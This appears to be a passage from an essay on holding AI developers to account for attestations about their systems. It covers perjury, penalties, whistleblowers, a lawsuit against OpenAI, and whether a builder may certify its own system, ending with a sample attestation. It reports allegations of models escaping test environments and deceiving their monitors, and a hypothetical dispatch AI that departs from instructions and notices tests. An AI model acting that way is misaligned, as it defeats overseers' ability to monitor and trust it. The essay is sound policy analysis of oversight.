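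This encourages a company to admit what it already knows, but one that expects to be penalized for whatever it finds may prefer not to look. Legislators could waive the penalty for faults that a developer finds and corrects before anyone gets hurt. The April 2024 draft of SB 1047 did something like this for developers that discovered soon after training that their forecast had been wrong.

### The dispute over perjury

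That draft also required developers to sign under penalty of perjury, which in California can mean up to four years in prison. In June 2024 the start-up incubator Y Combinator and a group of AI founders objected in a letter to lawmakers that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Senator Wiener replied in an open letter the following month that the clause would apply only to people who knowingly lied to the government, not to those who made good-faith mistakes.

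Wiener was right about the basic rule. California's Penal Code defines perjury as wilfully stating as true something the speaker knows to be false, so a person who believed the statement is not guilty. But section 125 treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as a statement known to be false. An officer who swore without qualification that an untrained model would have no dangerous abilities, but had no settled belief about it, could therefore have been at risk of perjury.

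A careful officer could have avoided this by swearing only to what they knew, for example that the planned model was smaller than an earlier one that had failed every hacking test. That statement would also have been more useful to readers than an unqualified assurance.

The critics' worry makes more sense as a fear of hindsight. Jurors have to infer what an officer believed from emails and meeting notes. After a disaster, one engineer's doubts in an old message could look like proof that the officer knew, even if ten other engineers had disagreed. Prosecutors would rarely bring such a case, but even a small chance of prison may deter an honest person from signing. It would also deter some dishonest people, as the clause was meant to.

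Lawmakers removed the perjury clause in August 2024. Wiener's office said that opponents had misrepresented it and that civil penalties would deter lying to the government well enough. But the bill's largest civil penalties applied only once a violation had caused harm or imminent danger. If an auditor had exposed a false statement before then, the state would have had much weaker sanctions than the perjury clause provided. SB 53 fixed this by penalizing false statements whether or not they cause harm, but its maximum penalty is far lower than the earlier bill's.

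### Harm too large, or found too late

A company can't pay more than it has. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examines how this weakens the incentive to take care. If a company with $50 million in assets might cause a $2 billion blackout, it has reason to take only about as much care as if the blackout would cost $50 million. The same limit applies to penalties for lying. A $500 million penalty costs this company at most $50 million, so if a lie has a 20 per cent chance of being proved, the penalty deters only lies worth less than $10 million to the company.

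The limit affects the largest developers too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the Texas blackouts of February 2021 cost the state's economy between $80 billion and $130 billion, more than OpenAI's reported annual revenue. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a suit by four nonprofit organisations against five AI developers, cites a warning that one of them, Anthropic, gave in documents for its share listing. Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so this is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect anyone to be able to pay for one.

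Compulsory insurance can make smaller companies more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take and sets their premiums accordingly. Insurers might sell only part of the cover needed for a regional blackout. A grid operator could still limit the possible loss by giving Dispatch 3 control of fewer circuits.

Penalties may also come too late. The claim that Dispatch 3 will perform well in rare shortages might turn out to be false only years after the operator authorized the system. By then the officer who signed may have left, and the system may have written some of the logs that could prove the case. The operator may also have let its dispatchers retire, in which case a judge who ordered the system switched off would risk another blackout.

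Enforcement can weaken when the public depends on a company, even if the evidence against it is good. In 2013 Eric Holder, then the US Attorney General, told senators that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them, because doing so could hurt the economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to prosecute. Prosecutors could have the same difficulty with a company whose software ran several regional grids.

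The problem would be worse if the courts depended on the system. Suppose a court had authorized an AI system to sort filings and summarise evidence, and someone then sued the developer for lying about the system's fitness. The system would help prepare the case about itself. If it had a slight tendency to leave out unfavourable evidence, the judge might never see it. A developer that foresaw this would have less reason to fear penalties when it signed the attestation. Judges could reduce the danger by handling any case about the system without it, as long as they kept enough staff who could do the work.

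Since a penalty can come too late, an operator has reason to secure part of it in advance. It could ask the developer to place money with a third party, who would release it after each winter in which independent readings from customers' meters matched the system's logs. A contract can do this without a trial, but only for failures that can be detected from the meter readings.

### The officer and the insider

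When a company pays a fine, the money comes from its shareholders, most of whom had nothing to do with the lie. Legislators therefore sometimes also penalise the person who signed the attestation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to $5 million and 20 years.

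A technology executive has also had to certify compliance personally. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue for the previous year, for breaking an earlier order on privacy. The settlement required Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its privacy programme. A false certification would expose him to personal civil and criminal penalties.

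The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seeks to hold Altman personally liable, without relying on a signed certificate, for harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused users in the state. It alleges that he took part in or approved the conduct at issue. For example, it claims that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and replaced months of safety tests with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

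These are allegations, and much of the complaint's account of Altman comes from press reports. Its fraud claim, about OpenAI's statements that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, is against the company alone. The claims against Altman include unfair practices and negligence, so they depend more on what he allegedly did than on any particular false statement. If he had signed an attestation about the GPT-4o tests, Florida would have had a definite statement to compare with the test records.

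Personal liability has two drawbacks: an officer knows only what others report, and a company could choose a signatory who knew very little. SB 1047 limited that choice by requiring the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign. Many chief executives who certify accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley first make their subordinates sign internal statements about their parts of the business. At a company like OpenAI, such a procedure might have brought what an internal team saw in May 2026 to someone who understood it, but it could also have produced dozens of signed statements that nobody read.

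Employees can make penalties more effective by raising the chance of proof. In the $100 million example, if insiders' reports raised that chance from 5 to 20 per cent, the penalty needed would fall from $2 billion to $500 million. This burdens an honest company very little, because its staff have no lie to report. In the MORSECORP case, the company's own head of security sued and was awarded $851,000, about 18 per cent of the settlement.

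SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it offers no reward for reporting. An engineer who discovered that Dispatch 3 was logging outages as maintenance would probably have to rely on general employment law for protection, because the discovery would not concern catastrophic risk.

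Legal protection may not be enough if insiders fear for their careers. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Insiders also cannot report a fault that nobody in the company has noticed. Their disagreements about how a system might behave in future will seldom prove that an officer lied.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of misleading the public. The suit shows what a state chooses to allege against an AI developer in such a case, but no court has ruled on the claims, so it can't yet show whether penalties work.

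According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to prevent them from breaking out and causing damage. The state says these statements were misleading because OpenAI did not follow its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI's promises were deceptive because it had developed models that fail to follow instructions and try to deceive their monitors.

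The statements about monitoring and test environments concern procedures, so a court can compare them with OpenAI's records of what it monitored, which alerts its staff received and how it isolated the models. The state can also cite what OpenAI conceded in its report on the July attack. A general promise to develop AI safely would be much harder to prove false.

The suit claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct was a public nuisance. Neither claim is under SB 53, but the state could still try to use SB 53 in its argument, because a breach of another law can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

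To show a fraudulent practice under the older law, the state needs to prove only that members of the public were likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI meant to deceive them. SB 53's ban is narrower and has the good-faith exception. The attack on Hugging Face caused nothing close to the deaths or damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have argued that the ban didn't cover its general statements about secure testing.

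The disadvantage is that the penalty could be small, depending on how a court counts violations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation proven at trial, as well as court orders, restitution and disgorgement. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, but not Altman. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, or about three minutes of the company's reported revenue. If it instead counted each person who had read a misleading statement, 40,000 readers would bring the total to $200 million.

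The other remedies may matter more to OpenAI than the penalty. Disgorgement could be expensive if the court attributes large profits to the alleged conduct, and an order to change how the company tests its models could slow its research. The state is also asking the court to stop the practices before they cause greater harm, which a later fine could not undo.

Proof will depend largely on information that OpenAI holds. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. The complaint says the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If companies fare better by staying silent than by answering, they will learn to stay silent. But the state sued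 partly over the alleged silence, and a court could order OpenAI to hand over the records.

OpenAI's past warnings, like its own count of incidents, have supplied evidence against it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's point that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Other developers may conclude that they should count fewer incidents and issue fewer warnings. They would have less reason to do so if the court gave OpenAI credit for what it disclosed and held it responsible for what it hid.

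In reply to the suit, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for identifying when its agents act against instructions or goals. These steps are relevant to whether the court needs to order changes, but they don't show whether the company's earlier statements were misleading. Even if every major lab faces the same challenge, as OpenAI objects, its description of its own monitoring could still be false.

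Other cases may reach more companies. The four nonprofits filed their suit on 12 November under the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty, but under the older law a company also has to consider lawsuits from private groups.

The FTC has also opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can act against deceptive statements, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order first and collects penalties if the company breaks it, as Facebook did. An AI developer might therefore pay little in fines for a first false statement but billions for a second one on the same subject.

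### Which statements a penalty can improve

Penalties work best on statements that someone can check against a record. The Dispatch 3 officer states that the system restored the frequency in all 60 simulations. If the logs show 59, the statement is false, and an officer who had read the logs knew it. If the chance of proving such a lie is 50 per cent, a $200 million penalty would be enough to deter the lie worth $100 million. With a well-protected insider, a smaller penalty could be enough.

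The officer also states that Dispatch 3 will perform as well in real shortages for as long as it holds authority. If it fails three winters later, that shows the forecast was wrong, but to punish the officer for lying, the state has to show that the officer did not believe the forecast when signing. If the chance of proving that is 1 per cent, the penalty needed is $10 billion, which most companies could not pay.

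American courts already treat the two kinds of statement differently. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about what a company had told investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it was formed, such as that the company called its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer. If courts applied the same reasoning to Dispatch 3, they wouldn't punish a developer for a mistaken forecast, but could hold it liable for concealing that the forecast wasn't based on any tests of severe winter storms.

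An operator can make penalties more effective by asking the developer to attest to records instead of forecasts. If a signer sincerely states that "Dispatch 3 will stay within its instructions", it is almost impossible to punish them when the system doesn't. But "Annex C lists every test we ran, including those it failed" is false if one test is missing, and the developer's staff would know. The operator can also ask for a new statement each year about the latest drills, shortages and changes to the model, so that the developer keeps vouching for things that have already happened.

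If the penalty were large enough and any falsehood had a fair chance of being proved, the operator would have good reason to believe those records. It would still have to decide for itself whether 60 simulated recoveries and a few real ones are enough to trust Dispatch 3 in a storm worse than any they covered.

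## Whether the builder of a system may also certify it

Suppose that the developer of Dispatch 3 is both well informed and honest. It states that the system is fit to decide which circuits lose power in a shortage. If the grid operator then switched the system on without asking anyone else, the developer would in effect be certifying its own product. One can defend this as follows:

1. There is a right answer to whether Dispatch 3 is fit to hold authority.
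2. The developer knows that answer better than anyone else.
3. Whoever knows the answer best should settle the question.
4. The developer should therefore settle it.

### From knowing best to being in charge

The argument has the same form as an old case for letting the wise govern, which *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out in four similar steps. Many democrats reply that political questions have no right answers, or that no small group knows them. The philosopher David Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead disputes the claim that those who know best should rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

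A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund points out that most people never consented to their government, so its authority must have some other basis. A household that Dispatch 3 cuts off is in a similar position, because the operator signed a contract with the developer but nobody asked for the household's consent.

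Estlund thinks expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including those who are mistaken, could accept the claim to expertise. Otherwise, if one religion were true, its believers could rule everyone else because they were right. The economist Bryan Caplan objected, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that when people ask why someone should rule, "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He added that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund had already conceded, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that some bosses can give a satisfactory answer to that question.

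Caplan is right that expertise should count for something. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) distinguishes two roles it might play. It might oblige others to obey the expert, or it might be a good reason to appoint the expert to an office whose authority comes from elsewhere. A grid operator hires dispatchers for their competence, but a retired dispatcher who knows the grid better than anyone on shift can't order a power cut. Similarly, Dispatch 3's fitness is a reason for the operator to authorize it, and the developer's statement is evidence of that fitness, but neither one authorizes the system.

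Viehoff allows that people should sometimes do as an expert tells them, as when a doctor on a plane directs a passenger who is trying to revive someone. But obeying an expert helps only if people can identify the expert more reliably than they could judge the matter themselves. A board that can't build Dispatch 3 can still check whether it restored the frequency. Its members can judge a developer's record on fairness, however, only by their own views of what is fair, so people who disagree about whether a smelter should lose power before a suburb will also disagree about who the experts are.

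### A developer proven to be unbiased

A separate objection to self-certification is the legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own case. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) identifies Dr Bonham's Case of 1610 as its leading English precedent. A college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and apparently kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Coke objected that the college could not be judge, minister and party at once.

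The obvious explanation for the principle is bias. Suppose a perfect test of motives showed that the officer who signed for Dispatch 3 would have reached the same verdict without owning any shares or facing any rival. If the principle were only about bias, there would then be no objection to the developer certifying its own system.

English courts have disqualified judges whom nobody accused of bias. In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* (1852), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had upheld a judgment in favour of a canal company in which he owned substantial shares. Lord Campbell said that no one could suppose the shares had influenced him "in the remotest degree", but the House of Lords set Lord Cottenham's decree aside, partly to teach lower courts to avoid even the appearance of such influence.

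In 1998 the House of Lords set aside one of its own orders in the extradition case of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was an unpaid director of a charity linked to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. According to a law report in The Independent, nobody alleged that he was actually biased. He also had no money at stake, so a nonprofit developer that strongly believes in its product could face the same objection.

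Concern about bias alone could still explain these cases. Courts can't read minds, so disqualifying every judge with an interest may just be an easy way to exclude the biased ones. The imaginary test would make such disqualification unnecessary, but only if the people bound by the decision knew about the test and had reason to believe it. If the developer supplied the proof, or only specialists could follow it, a household sitting in the dark would be no better off. Vermeule quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that an arbitrator who stands to gain has taken an unavoidable bribe, and "no man can be obliged to trust him".

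Even if everyone knew and believed the proof that the developer is unbiased, another of Hobbes's arguments would still apply. He wrote that however fit a man is to judge his own case, fairness gives both sides the same benefit, so if one may judge, the other may too. The developer, the smelter and the suburb are all parties to the question of who should lose electricity first, and each has a view. The proof shows that the developer is an honest party, but it doesn't give the developer's view of fairness more weight than the suburb's.

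This argument has little force when the question is whether Dispatch 3 restored the frequency in 60 simulations, because the suburb's opinion hardly matters there. For claims like that, the own-case principle rests almost entirely on the risk of bias and the difficulty of seeing it. If the developer were proven unbiased, only the risk of honest error would remain. For the value judgements, the principle also rests on the equal standing of the people affected.

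Vermeule notes that the Roman version of the principle that no one should judge their own case seems to derive from a rule that no man could testify for himself. Modern courts have dropped that rule, so a party may give evidence in its own case, even crucial evidence, while someone else decides. A developer's attestation can likewise serve as evidence when someone else decides whether its system should hold authority.

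### Nobody else can judge, and waiting is expensive

Vermeule himself calls the own-case principle a "misleading half-truth", and his reasons suggest the best replies on the developer's behalf.

One reply is that nobody else is competent to certify the system. Courts have a "rule of necessity" for such situations. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) sums it up in a court's phrase, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified". American federal judges use the rule to hear lawsuits about federal judges' pay. Vermeule doubts that judges need to do this, since a case that no impartial judge can hear could simply not go ahead. The doubt is stronger for Dispatch 3, because if nobody outside the company can tell whether the system is fit, the operator can leave the decisions with its dispatchers. The reply would be hard to resist only if the grid had no dispatchers left.

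A better argument for letting developers certify their own systems is that outsiders are competent but know less. But an operator can get the developer's knowledge without relying on its verdict, by requiring it to open its records to an examiner. Courts do accept some partiality in exchange for knowledge. In 1975 the US Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate doctors and then judge the charges against them, reasoning that banning this combination would make too much of modern government unworkable. But a medical board doesn't earn a fee for each doctor it clears, whereas a developer gets its contract by passing its own system.

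The next reply is that checks take time, and people suffer in the meantime. Suppose a fit Dispatch 3 would save the region $10 million a month and an unfit one would cost it $40 million. After hearing from a developer that vouches for half of its unfit systems, the operator is about 82 per cent confident. Authorizing the system at once would then gain about $1.2 million a month on average, so waiting three months for an outside check would cost about $3.5 million. But if the check catches half of the unfit systems, it saves about $3.5 million in every month that follows:

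0.176 × 0.5 × $40 million ≈ $3.5 million

The check would make up for the cost of the delay within about a month, provided nobody would otherwise have noticed the fault that soon. If the possible loss were smaller, or the developer rarely vouched for unfit systems, waiting could be the worse choice. The operator can recover some of the lost savings by using Dispatch 3 as an adviser while the examiner works.

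Requiring someone other than the builder to certify a system is harder in an emergency. Vermeule recalls Alexander Hamilton's argument that the president alone should be able to pardon rebels, because convening the legislature could take too long when "a week, a day, an hour" might be fatal. This is a good argument for letting someone act quickly, but not necessarily the seller. A regulator could give the operator's duty manager the power to authorize an unchecked system for 72 hours, with a public account afterwards.

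The hardest reply to answer is that outside certifiers have interests too. Auditors want repeat business, regulators want to avoid blame, and rival developers want the system to fail. Vermeule cites Justice Joseph Story, who wrote in 1816 that someone must have the last word and that whoever has it could abuse it. Replacing the developer with an auditor therefore moves the problem to the auditor, as the Gujarat auditors showed.

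Some conflicts of interest are worse than others. An auditor that loses a client suffers less than a developer that loses its product, and some conflicts are easy to remove. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also propose a body to audit the auditors. The bill that the California Legislature passed in 2024 would have set up a nine-member board with a seat for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

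Interests can also offset each other. Vermeule's example is a local tennis tournament without referees, where each player calls the balls that land on their own side. Players have a reason to call fairly while they still need fair calls in return, but their calls become more selfish as the match nears its end. Similarly, a developer that hopes to sell the same operator more systems has a reason to be honest, but a company about to be sold or go bankrupt has much less.

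### A signature that can block but not confer

If the developer knows the most about a system but shouldn't have the last word, the operator can require its signature without treating it as enough. Dispatch 3 would get control of circuits only if the developer signs, an examiner the developer didn't choose confirms the results, and the operator's board then authorizes the system under rules set by the operator's regulator. Any of the three could refuse, so the developer could not grant control alone.

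The philosopher Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund helps explain why the developer should have this negative power. As Caplan reports in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan accepts that expertise isn't sufficient reason to hold power over others, but argues that incompetence is a reason to withhold it. Brennan uses this to defend taking the vote from uninformed citizens, which many people would call unjust to them, but refusing Dispatch 3 control of a circuit doesn't wrong it. The developer's word can therefore disqualify the system even though it can't entitle it to anything. A refusal is also more credible than an endorsement because it goes against the developer's interest.

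The board's decision will sometimes be wrong. Estlund compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts, which bind people within limits even when mistaken, because a trial tends to reach the right answer and people can accept it as a procedure. Evidence, cross-examination and deliberation contribute to both. A household has more reason to put up with a bad decision by Dispatch 3 if it could have objected at a public hearing before the board voted, and a developer's signature gives it no such chance.

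Each extra signature also keeps out some good systems. If the developer refuses to sign for 5 per cent of fit systems, and the examiner independently fails 10 per cent of them, about one fit system in seven never reaches the board:

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145

That may be a fair price when the alternative is a competent dispatcher, but not where people are already failing at the job.

The developer could also misuse its veto. Suppose the operator has laid off its dispatchers, the attestation expires every year, and training new dispatchers would take months and cost $30 million. The developer could then refuse to renew its signature unless the operator paid almost that much more for the service, and could describe the refusal as caution. It could also withhold a signature to punish a regulator that was investigating it, or to hurt a customer that had begun buying from a rival. In these cases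 the refusal would give no information about the system, and the developer would be using its veto to control what others do.

An operator can use the contract to limit a developer's ability to stall by refusing to sign an attestation. A developer that refused would have to state within two weeks which fault or missing evidence it relied on, and would be as liable for a false reason as for a false attestation. An examiner would then look for the fault. Until the examiner reported, the system would act only with a dispatcher's approval, to keep people safe and give the developer little to gain from the delay. If the examiner found no fault and the developer's reason was a pretext, the regulator could keep the old attestation in force for a limited time.

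This makes the veto weaker at renewal than at the start, which seems right. Refusing a first signature takes nothing away from the operator, but by renewal a region may depend on the system, and the developer knows it. Keeping enough trained dispatchers to run the grid without Dispatch 3 protects the operator better than any clause.

A veto also fails when nobody is left to use it, for example because the developer has gone out of business or has published the model's weights and taken no interest in who runs them. The operator could then let another company sign, if that company has tested the system itself and accepts the same liability. If no company will sign, the operator should treat this as a refusal.

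### A model attestation

The statement below is an illustration, and its company, people and figures are invented. It is for a system that acts on its own while a dispatcher can cancel its orders.

A developer can certify its test results without certifying that its system is fit to hold authority. In a hypothetical example, the chief technology officer of the company that built Dispatch 3 signs a statement for a grid operator, its regulator and the public. It covers only version 3.2, with specified tools and settings, when the system chooses which circuits lose power in a declared shortage and a licensed dispatcher has at least two minutes to cancel each order. The statement lists every test of that version, including failures. The system restored the frequency in all 60 standard simulations, but failed in 3 of 12 that were more severe than any recorded shortage. It departed from its instructions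 in 8 of 10,000 runs and reported all eight departures, five of which the company cannot explain. Another of the company's models graded those runs, and people who regraded 500 of them disagreed with three grades. The officer also discloses that the system's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 240 runs, and that two of the eleven engineers who reviewed the results advised against signing. An examiner chosen by the regulator had access to the model's weights, training logs and staff for ten weeks, and the company could correct factual errors in the examiner's report but not its conclusions. The statement expires on a fixed date, or earlier if anyone changes the model, its tools or its settings. The officer promises to withdraw it within 24 hours if the system conceals a departure, if its orders in a real shortage differ from its simulated orders by more than a set margin, or if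 she learns that any part of the statement is false. The statement does not authorize the system's use, and she does not certify that the remaining risk is acceptable, that the order of cuts is fair, or that the system will behave in future as it did in the tests.

The signatory's account of what she read builds on SB 1047, which would have required the signing officer to give such an account. The 90 days of support serve a purpose also found in the bill, which would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

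SB 1047 did not require developers to disclose internal disagreement, and a company could evade such a requirement by choosing reviewers likely to agree. The bill did require a channel for anonymous employee reports, and developers would have had to share each report at least quarterly with the officers and directors it didn't implicate. A signatory who had to append those reports would find it harder to present a united company. Dissent should not be disqualifying, since almost any large team will contain a doubter. A statement that records no dissent may only mean that nobody felt free to object.

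The model attestation reports only test results on competence, propensities, security and correctability. It doesn't claim that these qualities will persist once the system holds power, because the developer has no evidence of that yet. It also doesn't judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether the system serves the right goals. Even a developer proven to be unbiased would be only one party among several on those questions. The regulator should answer them in public, preferably before it sees the test results, so that the results don't determine what counts as acceptable. The attestation also omits the word "fit", because it would imply all the claims left out.

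This doesn't require Marsh to say whether she would trust the system, which a critic could say lets the developer off lightly. The operator can ask her that separately and record her yes or no as an opinion. After a few years, it could compare such opinions with what the systems did and learn how reliable Northfield's opinion is.
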